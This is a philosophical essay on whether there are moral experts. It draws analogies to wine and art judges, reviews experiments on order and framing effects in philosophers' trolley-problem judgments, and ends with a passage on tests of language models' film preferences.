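Claire Kirwin, in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, uses this difference to defend realism about food. She imagines several people entering a professor's study. The janitor sees a banana skin in the wrong bin, while a botanist sees a rare orchid from Borneo on the windowsill. Both things are really there, but each visitor notices what their experience has prepared them for. Kirwin thinks that, in the same way, one person can hear what is good in a Beethoven quartet and another what is good in the blues,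 and each has some "value-expertise" that the other lacks. Vanilla and peanut-butter-cup ice cream are both good, in different ways. Someone who dislikes ice cream is missing something, as a colour-blind person is, but has made no mistake. Kirwin keeps words such as "mistake", "ought" and "blame" for certain kinds of value, and thinks this is a good way to mark out the moral kind.

Kirwin's main evidence is the experience of acquiring a taste. When she learned to like whisky with a friend's help, she seemed to discover flavours that had been there all along. Ducasse's objection to Smith also applies to her, since people tend to describe any change towards their present taste as progress. Kirwin replies that a change can also feel like a loss. In her twenties she loved the films of Jean-Luc Godard, and now she mostly watches reruns of crime dramas and thinks she has lost some patience and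 stamina. This is a fair reply, but people who come to like Godard rarely say they regret losing their taste for crime dramas, perhaps because we judge our own changes by what educated people admire.

Kirwin's account also does little to explain wine judging. It explains how people can like different things without anyone being wrong, and she says that preferring a flavour need not mean thinking it the best. But a judge who gives one wine a gold medal and another a bronze is saying that the first is better.

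Judging well is different from making judgments that others have to act on. An expert on etiquette can tell you which fork to use, and you can reasonably not care. So a defender of the argument from taste can accept that moral demands bind us categorically and culinary ones don't, and still say that a person could be skilled at judging both.

Bindingness causes more trouble if it is part of what moral words mean. Kalf, in a doctoral thesis defending error theory, argues that various moral statements carry a non-negotiable commitment to categorical demands. If there are no such demands, those statements are untrue. Verdicts on food carry no such commitment, so there could be food critics who know the truth about food even if there were no moral truths to know. On this view, culinary facts are easier to defend than moral ones, although people usually find moral facts easier to believe in. A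 moral realist could respond by giving up the commitment. Townend defends a form of moral realism on which moral reasons lack any special authority and are more like our other reasons than people usually think. That keeps moral facts but concedes most of what Loeb said about them.

### A geographer and a moral adviser

McGrath set out her puzzle in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). Cory Davia and Michele Palmira restate it in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* with an example. Luc asks Sarah, who knows a lot of geography, where Tartu is, and believes her when she says it is in Estonia. John regards Stephanie as a moral expert. She tells him that eating meat is permissible, and he believes it for no other reason. Luc's behaviour seems fine and John's seems suspicious. As an argument, the puzzle has three premises:

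1. If moral realism is true, there are moral experts.
2. If there are moral experts, deferring to them should not be suspicious.
3. Moral deference does seem suspicious.

The conclusion is that moral realism is false. This doesn't follow from the premises alone, because the third is about how deference seems. We also have to assume that the appearance is accurate, or that anti-realism explains it best. McGrath offered the argument to show how hard the puzzle is for realists, not to refute realism, and she endorsed one response as the most promising.

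The suspicion concerns pure deference, in which both people know the same non-moral facts. It doesn't arise when a donor asks a friend in the charity sector which charity saves the most lives per dollar. It also doesn't arise when a teacher asks a colleague to suggest a fair grade for a disruptive student, because the teacher's annoyance gives him reason to distrust his own judgment. McGrath gave Pierson and Gibert a purer example. A man has looked at all the information about factory farming and thinks that eating meat is fine, but he is a vegetarian because his wife told him that eating meat is wrong. His reason seems strange, though nobody would find it strange if he turned left because his wife has a better sense of direction.

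Disagreement doesn't seem to explain why moral deference is more suspicious than most other deference. Davia and Palmira ask us to imagine someone who believes that torturing babies is wrong only because a friend told him so. Hardly anyone disputes that torturing babies is wrong, yet we would wonder why he needed to ask. They concede that some non-moral deference is also suspicious, such as deference about whether God exists, and suggest that deference becomes more suspicious the closer a subject is to a person's sense of who they are.

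McGrath considered and rejected a simple anti-realist explanation of why deferring to a moral expert seems odd, which is that there are no moral facts for the expert to report. It would be silly to start cheering for the Yankees on an expert's advice, because everyone knows cheering doesn't state a fact. But most people don't think of morality like that. They argue about abortion and try to change the law, which is not how people behave about matters of opinion. If they believe there are correct answers, the truth of anti-realism can't explain why deference seems odd to them.

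This depends on what ordinary people think, and Loeb doubts that their views are consistent. *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry (2014)* discusses his later suggestion that research might find everyday moral talk too confused for any standard theory to fit. If he is right, the same person could treat abortion as a question with a correct answer and moral advice as someone else's opinion. Anti-realism could then be part of the explanation after all, because people half believe it.

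Some people who reject realism also face the puzzle. Christine Korsgaard thinks that anyone who acts is committed to certain moral principles, so what is right doesn't depend on whom you ask. Davia and Palmira point out that her view faces the same question about experts, and they criticize McGrath's 2011 paper for exempting it. McGrath's remarks about constructivists in the podcast suggest that she agrees with Davia and Palmira.

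### Is the adviser really an expert?

Davia and Palmira solve the puzzle by denying that John's case is like Luc's. They use Thomas Kelly's definition of epistemic peers as people who are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on a question and equally intelligent, thoughtful and free from bias. In a pure case, John and Stephanie know the same non-moral facts and neither has impaired judgment, so they are peers and Stephanie is not an expert compared with John.

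It would be odd to defer completely to a peer on any subject. Two of McGrath's examples support this. In one, a mathematician simply defers to an equally competent colleague. In the other, two people are looking out of the same window and one asks the other what the weather is like. Philosophers disagree about what to do when a peer disagrees with you, but even those who recommend the most humility say that you should split the difference or suspend judgment, not adopt your peer's view.

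Two people who know the same facts and are equally intelligent may still not be peers. A chess grandmaster and an equally bright beginner see the same board, and neither is biased, but the beginner should believe the grandmaster about who is winning. Two people can drink the same wine and differ in how well they judge its balance. If ethics requires a skill of this kind, Stephanie may have more of it than John without knowing more facts.

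Davia and Palmira could answer that moral skill is part of a person's cognitive equipment, so the case isn't pure if Stephanie has more of it. But then pure cases exclude differences in moral skill by definition. McGrath described pure deference in the podcast as deferring to someone because you think their moral judgment is better. The man who defers to his wife may be right that her judgment is better, and people would still find his answer odd.

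Davia and Palmira also argue that anyone who uses the puzzle against realism can't appeal to special moral evidence that Stephanie has and John lacks, because such evidence would presuppose the moral facts the argument is meant to cast doubt on. This is a good reply to that opponent, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether to trust a moral adviser. Davia and Palmira accept that there may be moral experts to whom we can sometimes defer without suspicion, and claim only that the suspicious cases involve no such experts.

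Their treatment of people who have no opinion seems forced. Suppose John has never considered whether eating meat is wrong. They reason that he is therefore unfamiliar with the evidence, that Stephanie, as his peer, must be too, and that relying on someone unfamiliar with the evidence is obviously a bad idea. But John may know a great deal about farms and animals without ever having considered the question.

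McGrath's preferred explanation is that in ethics we want to understand why an act is right, and not only know that it is. She describes an ideal of "doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right". A man falls short of that ideal if he avoids meat because his wife told him to, even if she is correct. This would explain why geography is different, since few people mind not understanding why Tartu is in Estonia.

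Davia and Palmira object with two cases. In one, you know that a neurosurgeon will erase your memory of how you reached a decision, so thinking it through yourself would bring you no lasting understanding. In the other, you know that a panel of excellent philosophers will discuss the question with you afterwards, so you will understand it whatever you do now. They think deference is suspicious in both cases, even though it doesn't affect how much you end up understanding. They also compare the duty to seek understanding with the duty to develop your talents, which you can satisfy by learning blues harmonica or Thai cooking and needn't pursue at every opportunity. If the two duties are alike, a moral philosopher who has thought hard for decades could occasionally defer without failing in any duty, yet they think her deference would still seem suspicious. They admit that intuitions about such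 strange cases are unreliable.

The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) raises a simpler objection. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a moral question has no understanding of it to lose, so believing a reliable adviser leaves her better off. Deferring may be less than ideal without being bad, just as taking a taxi is less healthy than walking but better than not arriving. On this view, understanding may still be what deference lacks, but that is no reason to ignore a good adviser.

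### Taking a critic's word

People are similarly reluctant to defer to others about beauty. You can say "I hear the film is superb" after reading a review, but if you say "It's superb" and then admit you haven't seen it, listeners will feel misled. Kant wrote that a hundred voices praising a building can't force a person to find it beautiful. Covaci (2019) counts aesthetic deference among the suspicious kinds, along with deference about what is good for oneself, and looks for one account of what is wrong with all of them.

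The British philosopher Robert Hopkins distinguished two possible reasons for such reluctance. He did so for moral testimony in 2007, and then for aesthetic testimony in an article that followed McGrath's in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophy*. The first reason is that another person's word might be unable to give you knowledge about right and wrong or about beauty. The second is that it might give you such knowledge, but some further norm forbids you to use it. Hopkins thought the second was the better form of the view in both fields. In ethics, he suggested that the norm requires you to grasp for yourself the moral reasons for a belief, though he left open whether there is such a requirement.

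If Hopkins's second reason is right, deference can be wrong even when there are facts and the expert knows them. The oddness of moral deference would then be no evidence for or against moral facts, just as a ban on calculators in an arithmetic exam is no reason to doubt that sums have answers.

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills has also written about both kinds of testimony. She treats moral understanding as a set of abilities: a person who understands why a lie was wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and reach the right verdict when the details change. Being told that the lie was wrong gives her none of these abilities. In her work on art, Hills observes that we trust critics, but usually only until we can make up our own minds. We go to an exhibition because a critic praised it, and stop relying on the critic once we are there. In *Is moral understanding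 a kind of moral vision?* (2024), Hills finds it promising to identify moral understanding with moral perception. That would bring her moral expert close to Sibley's person of taste, who sees that a vase is graceful where others see only its curve.

Hills's provisional trust works well for art because we can usually look at the work again. But many moral decisions have to be made once and quickly, and mistakes may harm someone else. David Enoch defends moral deference, arguing that we should reduce our risk of doing wrong and that deferring to a more reliable person is often the way to do it. A man unsure about eating meat could stop because he trusts his wife's judgment, and this would seem cautious. It becomes odd when he announces that eating meat is wrong but can't say why. Similarly, it is sensible to buy a ticket because of a good review, but not to recite the review as one's own opinion.

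### Experts without independent facts

Goldman's definition of an expert requires true beliefs, and he set violinists aside because their excellence is a skill. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024), in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, find a similar division in the literature on moral expertise. Some accounts describe the moral expert as an authority whom others have reason to believe, some as a person skilled at acting well, and some as both. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce see no convincing reason to reduce moral expertise to either authority or skill alone. An anti-realist will find the skilled agent easier to accommodate than the authority, but still has to explain how the agent can get things wrong, because there is no skill where mistakes are impossible.

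With his quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn tries to allow for moral mistakes without independent moral facts. He is a noncognitivist, so he thinks that "slavery is wrong" expresses an attitude of disapproval. But people also say that it is *true* that slavery is wrong, and wonder whether they are mistaken about other things. Blackburn calls this way of talking "the propositional grammar of ethics". *The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments (2014)* sets this phrase beside an objection from the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that moral argument makes sense only if moral judgments can be true or false. Blackburn wants to show that a noncognitivist has earned the right to talk this way. On his view, calling it true that slavery is wrong expresses the same disapproval again.

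For the quasi-realist, a moral mistake is an attitude that a person would give up if their outlook improved. Suppose a father sees nothing wrong with hitting his children, then wonders whether he is mistaken. He is wondering whether he would come to disapprove if he knew more about what it does to them, imagined it better, or noticed that he condemns the same thing in others. A moral expert would be someone whose attitudes have already been through more of these improvements than most people's. Such an expert resembles Hume's true judge, whose responses to poems have been improved in a similar way.

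What counts as an improvement is itself a moral question, and the father has to answer it from the attitudes he has now. He might regard growing more tender-hearted as going soft. The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2007 that this has an uncomfortable result. If my mistakes are the attitudes I would lose through changes I regard as improvements, then I can't be mistaken in an attitude I would keep through all such changes, although other people can be mistaken in equally stable attitudes. Blackburn has rejected the charge that this is smug. A quasi-realist can at least say that nobody knows which of his attitudes are that stable, so everyone has reason to listen to others.

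McGrath's puzzle returns here, because a quasi-realist who can explain why we talk of moral truth and error has also explained why some people would get it right more often. Allan Gibbard, whose view is similar, says that, under the right conditions, I must count the fact that someone else finds a norm credible in favour of accepting it. Davia and Palmira leave open whether views like his face the puzzle. Such views probably do, and the quasi-realist will need to borrow an explanation, such as one based on understanding or on Hopkins's norm.

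Severini defines a moral expert as someone with superior understanding. This understanding is partly a matter of feeling, so another person can't acquire it by being told something. That would explain why moral testimony seems suspicious, since an adviser can pass on a claim but not the understanding that makes her an expert. McGrath considered a related idea from Gilbert Ryle but abandoned it. Ryle had noticed that people don't seem to forget the difference between right and wrong the way they forget dates, and concluded that knowing the difference involves caring about it. McGrath objected that the belief comes first. If you convince me that I owe you more respect, my feelings and conduct change afterwards, so a belief I got from testimony should be able to change them too.

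Howard's *Sentimentalism about Moral Understanding* gives a reason to doubt this. He argues that someone can know that a fact gives her a moral reason to act and still be unable to act *for* that reason, because doing so takes an attitude that the knowledge doesn't supply. A man might know from his wife that an animal's suffering is a reason not to eat it, yet avoid meat out of respect for her, unmoved by the suffering. Many people seem to be like this, but what they lack might still include further beliefs.

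Someone could accept all of this and still be a moral realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* treats the claim that feelings are central to moral understanding as logically independent of sentimentalist claims about what moral facts are. Severini goes further and describes a moral understanding that doesn't require moral truths.

On her account, a moral mistake can't simply be a false belief. It would have to be a failure of understanding, such as feeling nothing about a cruelty one can describe well, or condemning a lie without being able to say what was wrong with it or recognize the same fault in a new case. Such failures are real, and other people can often detect them. But a person can avoid them all and still have terrible values. An articulate slave owner might feel strongly about order and loyalty, explain these values well, and apply them consistently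 to new cases.

Astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe had a coherent but false understanding of the planets, and we can still call them experts because they predicted where the planets would appear. The slave owner has no comparable success. To deny that he is an expert, Severini has to say that some feelings are wrong to have, and she can't explain this by saying that they lead him to false beliefs. She could require that an expert's feelings stay the same once he is fully acquainted with the lives of the people affected, and the slave owner's might not. That requirement is reasonable, but someone has to judge that it is the right one.

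## Moral philosophers as candidate experts

Moral philosophers are the obvious people to test for expertise in ethics. They spend years studying moral arguments, universities give them degrees, and hospitals and governments ask for their advice. Researchers have also run experiments on them that resemble blind tastings, in which everyone judges the same cases but the order or wording varies between participants.

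### Singer's case for moral expertise

For much of the twentieth century, many English-speaking philosophers denied that they knew more than other people about right and wrong. Ayer thought it silly and presumptuous for a philosopher to pose as a champion of virtue, and C. D. Broad said that moral philosophers had no special information on the subject. Peter Singer, one of the two philosophers McGrath compares, challenged this view in a three-page article, *Moral experts* (1972), when he was a young lecturer at Oxford. Singer (2024) looks back on the article in a lecture about the "startling change" in moral philosophy since he arrived at Oxford in 1969.

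Singer argues that reaching a sound moral conclusion takes work. Someone deciding whether to eat meat has to gather information, work out which of it is relevant, and combine it with a basic moral position. She also has to watch for bias, because she may want to go on eating meat. Singer argues in *Writings on an Ethical Life* that we can reasonably expect better conclusions from a person who knows moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time to think than from someone who has neither advantage.

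This is plausible, but much of the work is finding out facts, which a vet or a farmer might do better. Singer later gave a clearer account of the philosopher's contribution in *The Reproduction Revolution* (1984), written with Deane Wells. As Bina and colleagues summarise it, a moral expert understands moral concepts and the main ethical theories, argues well and spots other people's fallacies, and knows the relevant facts. Philosophical training supplies the first two, and a philosopher can look up the facts when someone asks for advice.

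Bina and colleagues also describe a longer list of requirements by Schaefer and Savulescu, who say that a reliable moral judge reasons logically, understands moral concepts, gets the facts right, is willing to change her mind, understands other people's points of view, and avoids bias. Like the traits of Hume's true judge, these are things we can check about an adviser even when we can't check the advice. One bias they include, letting the way a question is framed affect your answer, is easy to test for.

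Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan surveyed more than 4,000 philosophers from almost a hundred countries, about a third of whom had served as advisers on ethics. Nearly half said that philosophers have both better analytical skills in moral matters and better knowledge of what is right in particular cases, and almost 40% said they have only the better analytical skills. This confidence is weak evidence of expertise, since wine judges were presumably also confident in their abilities before Hodgson tested them.

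### The credentials problem

Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that even if moral experts exist, the rest of us can't identify them, which he called the credentials problem. Suppose a woman asks an adviser whether to stop her father's medical treatment, and the adviser says yes. To confirm that this is right, she would already have to know the answer, and then she wouldn't need an adviser. Another moral expert could confirm the answer, but wouldn't need to ask for it.

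In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), Cholbi argues that we want experts because we want advice we can trust, so a person whose advice nobody has reason to trust can't do an expert's job, however much she knows. He compares her to a chair that nobody can reliably sit on. He also thinks an expert must know much more about right and wrong than most people, who already know there is a presumption against lying, causing injury, and breaking promises.

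Novices can't check a moral philosopher's claims for themselves, but they can't check a quantum physicist's claims about particles either. They judge the physicist by indirect signs, such as qualifications and the agreement of other physicists. Bina and colleagues point out that these signs work badly in ethics, because they depend on people agreeing about how to measure an expert's reliability. A medical degree is evidence of expertise because medical schools can find out whether their graduates' patients recover.

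Cholbi's claim that the credentials problem is insurmountable seems too strong. The woman can rule out an adviser who misunderstands her father's illness, contradicts himself, or stands to inherit. She can also use the ordinary moral knowledge that Cholbi says she has to turn down an adviser who recommends something cruel. But two well-informed, consistent and decent advisers may still disagree about her father, and she has no obvious way to decide which is the better judge. So the problem remains in the hard cases, which are the ones that make people want an expert.

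Checking whether advisers follow their own advice might help identify moral experts. Cholbi thought that an account of moral expertise should rule out experts who are indifferent to what they recommend, and most of us would hesitate to trust one. Bina and colleagues disagree, because being good at judging hard cases doesn't guarantee good behaviour, just as a doctor who smokes can still be right about smoking.

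### The expertise defence

Moral philosophers often use verdicts on imaginary cases as evidence. If a theory implies that a surgeon may kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, they count that against the theory. In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers started putting such cases to ordinary people and found that apparently irrelevant details changed their answers. Many philosophers replied that untrained people's mistakes don't show that trained philosophers make them too, an argument known as the expertise defence. Timothy Williamson, for example, wrote that we don't expect physicists to stop work because undergraduates are bad at laboratory experiments.

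Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the expertise defence needs philosophers' intuitions to be both different from other people's and better, meaning less likely to depend on irrelevant factors. Defenders have mostly argued for this by analogy. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, for example, compared philosophy to mathematics. Ordinary people have unreliable intuitions about infinite series, but nobody takes this as a reason to doubt mathematicians.

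Jesper Ryberg objected in 2013 that ethics differs from mathematics and chess in two ways. Almost everyone has an immediate opinion about a moral dilemma, whereas most people have none about a difficult proof or chess position, so philosophers' opinions don't seem to come from special experience. Mathematicians and chess players can also find out how good their intuitions were, because a proof turns out to be valid or a player wins. According to Ryberg, a philosopher who rejects a theory because it conflicts with her intuition doesn't later discover whether she was right.

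Rini accepts both differences for the sake of argument, but thinks the analogies with physics, medicine and law still hold. People who have never studied physics readily predict how objects will move, and patients diagnose themselves. Physicists and doctors are experts anyway, so a field can have experts even when novices are confident in their own judgments.

She answers Ryberg's other point by arguing that moral philosophers do check their intuitions against other intuitions and against principles. She argues that physicists check observations against other observations in much the same way, and that lawyers check judgments against precedents. She also argues that we can test what we see only against our other perceptions, yet we think piano tuners and wine connoisseurs have perceptual expertise.

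This seems less convincing. To check a wine taster, somebody has to read the label, which involves perception, but reading is a different ability from tasting and one that nearly everybody has. An electronic tuner can show that a piano tuner is wrong, and a physicist's prediction can fail in front of people who don't accept her theory. Rini replies in a footnote that such checks may themselves depend on theory. That is true, but they can still surprise the theorists. Law is the closest match to ethics, because no instrument can show that a court misread a statute. But a legal system has a highest court whose ruling settles the matter for practical purposes, and ethics has no such court.

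Rini admits that the defence is easy to maintain as long as critics have to prove that philosophers are unreliable, because a defender can replace any analogy that fails with another. She suggests that critics would do better to show directly that philosophers are as prone to bias as everyone else.

### Trolleys and order effects

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tried to do this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave moral dilemmas in different orders to 324 philosophers, 753 academics from other fields, and 1,389 people outside universities. Some were versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, you can save five people from a runaway vehicle by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can save the five by pushing someone into its path.

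Among philosophers who saw Push first, 73% rated the two acts as morally equivalent, compared with 54% of those who saw Switch first. The other two groups showed order effects of about the same size. Later, the philosophers considered the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. This is a common reason for judging Push worse than Switch. Of the philosophers who saw Push first, 46% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of the others. They seemed to be choosing a principle to fit verdicts that partly depended on the order of the questions.

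One could object that these philosophers weren't specialists or hadn't thought carefully. Schwitzgebel and Cushman addressed this in a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors who specialised in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were asked to use the time to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond to other versions of the case.

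Everyone rated Switch and one other case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was either Push or Drop. In Drop, you pull a lever that drops the person through a trapdoor, so you never touch him. Switch averaged 3.2 among people who saw it first and 4.2 among people who saw it second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Order had a smaller effect on ratings of Drop (0.31) and Push (0.18).

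The participants also chose between ways of responding to a disaster. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A saves 200 for certain, while programme B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. The other version describes the same programmes by how many people will die. In both versions, each programme saves 200 people on average.

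| Verdict | Who gave it | Share giving it in each condition | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch are equally bad or good | All participants | 24% with Switch first, 45% with Push first | 21 points |
| Drop and Switch are equally bad or good | All participants | 46% with Switch first, 70% with Drop first | 24 points |
| The two trolley cases are equally bad or good | Professors specialising in ethics | 26% with Switch first, 56% with Switch second | 30 points |
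| The two trolley cases are equally bad or good | Other philosophers | 42% with Switch first, 52% with Switch second | 10 points |
| The risky programme is better | Philosophers | 32% with "saved", 79% with "die" | 47 points |
| The risky programme is better | Non-philosophers | 43% with "saved", 83% with "die" | 40 points |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman randomly assigned each person a version, so each gap in responses between versions is a rough minimum for the share of people whose answer depended on the version. Nearly half of the philosophers would have chosen differently about the disaster if the wording had been different.

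Order and wording affected philosophers no less than the other graduates, and the samples were large enough that even a small advantage would probably have shown up. Philosophers who knew the trolley problem already, claimed expertise on it, or already had a settled opinion did no better than the rest. People who had to wait took about twice as long to answer, but order and wording affected them just as much. The ethics professors' large shift in the table could be a coincidence, because only 99 of them were in that comparison and the gap between them and other philosophers narrowly missed statistical significance.

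The wording may be relevant to the choice. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same wording should then produce the same choices whenever people read it, but participants who had already seen a similar problem with the opposite wording were closer to an even split.

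The second study also found that philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine of double effect no longer depended on order, as it had in 2012; 59% endorsed it when Switch came first and 62% when Switch came second. So the evidence that philosophers adjust their general principles to fit their verdicts is weaker than the evidence that their verdicts are unstable. Philosophers did show one sign of such adjustment. Those who had read Push were less likely than those who had read Drop to say that harming someone face to face is better than harming them impersonally (22% against 32%). Non-philosophers showed no clear difference.

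### Later tests

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of this field, finds signs that journals have favoured positive results, but concludes that order effects on moral judgment are probably real. It casts much more doubt on studies claiming that disgust or clean smells change people's moral judgments. The order of dilemmas seems to matter most in borderline cases, and is unlikely to change judgments of clear ones, such as whether murder for fun is wrong.

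The best evidence for philosophers comes from Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a preregistered study that tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one scenario, called Focus, Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noise. For some, the statement ended by saying that the five would be saved, and for others, by saying that the fisherman would be killed.

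Across all five scenarios, framing affected both philosophers and laypeople, and the difference in the size of the effect was not statistically significant. But the philosophers were less biased than the laypeople in two scenarios, Focus and a version of the disaster problem. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged that the advantage in Focus might not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests, though the one in the disaster problem would.

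Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no such advantage in the disaster problem. This may be because they compared philosophers with people who had graduate degrees in other subjects, whereas Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with laypeople. If so, the advantage may come from education in general, or from being used to reading carefully worded questions. Tobia and colleagues found another bias in philosophers, a tendency to judge one's own actions differently from other people's, but Horvath and Wiegmann think it is probably not a real effect in either group.

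Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that the expertise defence might hold for particular biases in particular circumstances, but that we could find out which ones only through experiments. *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* likewise proposes a conditional view of philosophers' expertise, with hypotheses for further experiments. This position is sensible, but a philosopher who wants to rely on her intuition about a new case would have to wait for the results.

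### Philosophers and the four signs

These experiments mostly test consistency, and philosophers do poorly on them. But Hodgson could identify which wine judges gave the same wine a bronze and a gold, because each judge tasted it three times. Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared groups of people who saw different versions, so they can't identify which philosophers would have changed their minds. They doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the most famous papers on the trolley problem, would have judged the cases equivalent in one order and different in the other. Some philosophers may be very consistent. Some wine judges also seemed to be, but Hodgson found that they were only average in other years.

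Philosophers may be better at noticing fine differences. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which philosophers were better than psychology students at setting aside associations of a word that don't fit its context, a useful skill for reading moral dilemmas. But they were just as prone as the students to a related bias that this skill should have protected them from. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also mention research in which philosophers did unusually well on mathematical puzzles designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than teachers did.

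Philosophers are strongest on the fourth sign, giving reasons that others can test. Anyone can read an argument about abortion, look for a false premise, and think of a counterexample. This exposes bad arguments, but a good argument can still start from a premise that someone accepts only because of the order in which they considered the cases.

Philosophers do not agree on which moral theory is correct. In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers ran the second PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, and nearly 1,800 replied. About 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character. About 32% favoured deontology, which emphasises duties and constraints, and 31% consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. These figures include some respondents who chose more than one theory.

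Philosophers agreed more about cases. About 63% would turn the trolley in Switch and 13% would not, while 56% would not push the man in Push and 22% would. But ratings of Switch shifted the most when Schwitzgebel and Cushman changed the order of the cases, so some of this agreement may depend on the order in which philosophers usually encounter them. Teachers often introduce Switch before Push.

The survey also bears on step 2 of the argument from taste, which denies that there are independent facts about which works are good. About 44% of respondents thought that aesthetic value is objective, which contradicts step 2, and 41% thought it is subjective. About 62% favoured moral realism and 26% anti-realism. Philosophers therefore accept moral facts more readily than facts about beauty, which is the common attitude that Hanson thinks nobody has justified. The survey can't settle whether there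 are facts of either kind, though, since we are asking whether philosophers are experts on value in the first place.

### Theorists, practitioners and judges

According to Cholbi, Julia Driver distinguishes between expertise in judging what is right, in doing what is right, and in analysing what morality is. She compares this to language, where a fluent speaker, a grammarian and a poet are all experts, but being good at one of these things doesn't make someone good at the others. Singer's expert is a theorist with some claim to be a good judge. Other philosophers think we should look for moral experts among people who act well.

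Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described how such people might acquire their skill. A child starts with a rule, such as never lie. She then learns that the rule has exceptions, for example when the truth would get someone badly hurt. After much practice she sees what to do in familiar situations without thinking about rules, and goes back to principles only when a situation is new. Matt Stichter criticises the psychology in this account, but agrees that a skilled moral agent often can't explain how she knew what to do. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) also emphasises tacit knowledge, which people pick up through experience and can't fully put into words.

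Bina and colleagues discuss Paulina Sliwa's example of Julie, who is kind and honest and reliably does the right thing. Asked why, she shrugs and says it would be unkind not to help. Many people would sooner go to Julie than to a professor of ethics. But she would lack the fourth sign, because she can't give reasons that others could test. Singer also wrote that an unreflective person could live well by her society's moral code only if the code were perfect and undisputed. Julie's habits could be cruel in ways that neither she nor her neighbours noticed.

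A winemaker resembles the person who acts well, and a philosopher who writes about what makes wine good resembles the theorist. A competition judge is what Driver calls an expert judge. She gives verdicts on particular wines that other people made, and she has a practitioner's training, mainly tasting and being corrected, much as the Dreyfus brothers describe. But unlike Julie, she knows enough theory to give reasons, such as that the acidity hides the other flavours.

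Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested moral philosophers, whose training may not prepare them to judge particular cases. Most of them spend far more time on arguments and theories than on cases that somebody has to decide. Clinical ethicists, who advise doctors, patients and families in hospitals, are more like wine judges because they work on real cases. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* lists principles that ethicists agree on, such as that patients who are capable of deciding are allowed to make bad decisions or refuse all treatment.

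Cholbi thinks that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct moral theory, so he would say that these ethicists are experts only if they know it. On his view, if utilitarianism is true, a moral expert must be a utilitarian. Harvard's clinical ethicists reply that their competence doesn't depend on this debate. The comparison with wine favours them. Langford could recognise a good fino without having a theory of good wine, and the critics Robinson and Parker both knew Bordeaux well although they disagreed about what it should taste like.

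Agreement among clinical ethicists is weaker evidence than it looks, because hospitals and courts have written many of these principles into policy and law, and ethicists who ignored them wouldn't keep their jobs. According to the same page, many hard cases depend on medical uncertainty, such as whether a patient is in pain, so an ethicist may earn a good reputation mostly by asking the right factual questions. One could test ethicists for consistency as Hodgson tested wine judges, by hiding the same case several times among thirty consultations, with the names and incidental details changed. The test would not help them improve as tasters can, because an ethicist who gives the wrong advice may never find out, while a taster can check a guess about the grape against the label.

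## Language models as critics of film, images and writing

An AI system that judged films or stories well would be a closer precedent than any wine judge for an AI system that judged conduct well. It would also be easier to test, since a language model can compare thousands of pairs without fatigue. Researchers have recently run such tests on films, photographs and short fiction.

### Films judged by their titles

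*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) tests whether models prefer critically acclaimed films or box-office hits. Of its 200 films, 80 are on a list compiled from decades of critics' ballots but are not among the highest-grossing films, 80 are among the highest-grossing but not on the critics' list, and 40 are on both lists. Jee and Shaw showed eight models two titles at a time, with their years, and asked "Which of these two films do you prefer?" The models could answer only A or B. Without that restriction, many models give an evasive answer because developers train them not to take sides.

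Each model made 20,000 comparisons, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry method to turn them into a ranking. The method gives every film a strength, and a film's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two films' strengths. A film of strength 3 should beat a film of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. If a third film beats the film of strength 3 in 75% of comparisons, its strength is 9, and it should beat the film of strength 1 in 90% of comparisons, even if the two were never compared.

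All eight models usually chose the film that critics admired over the hit, and in every family the larger model did so more often.

| Developer | Smaller model chose the acclaimed film | Larger model chose the acclaimed film |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 70.3% (GPT-5.4 Nano) | 87.8% (GPT-5.4) |
| Mistral | 77.1% (Mistral Small 3.2) | 84.1% (Mistral Large 3) |
| Alibaba | 66.3% (Qwen2.5-Turbo) | 79.7% (Qwen2.5-Plus) |
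| Anthropic | 65.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 77.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |

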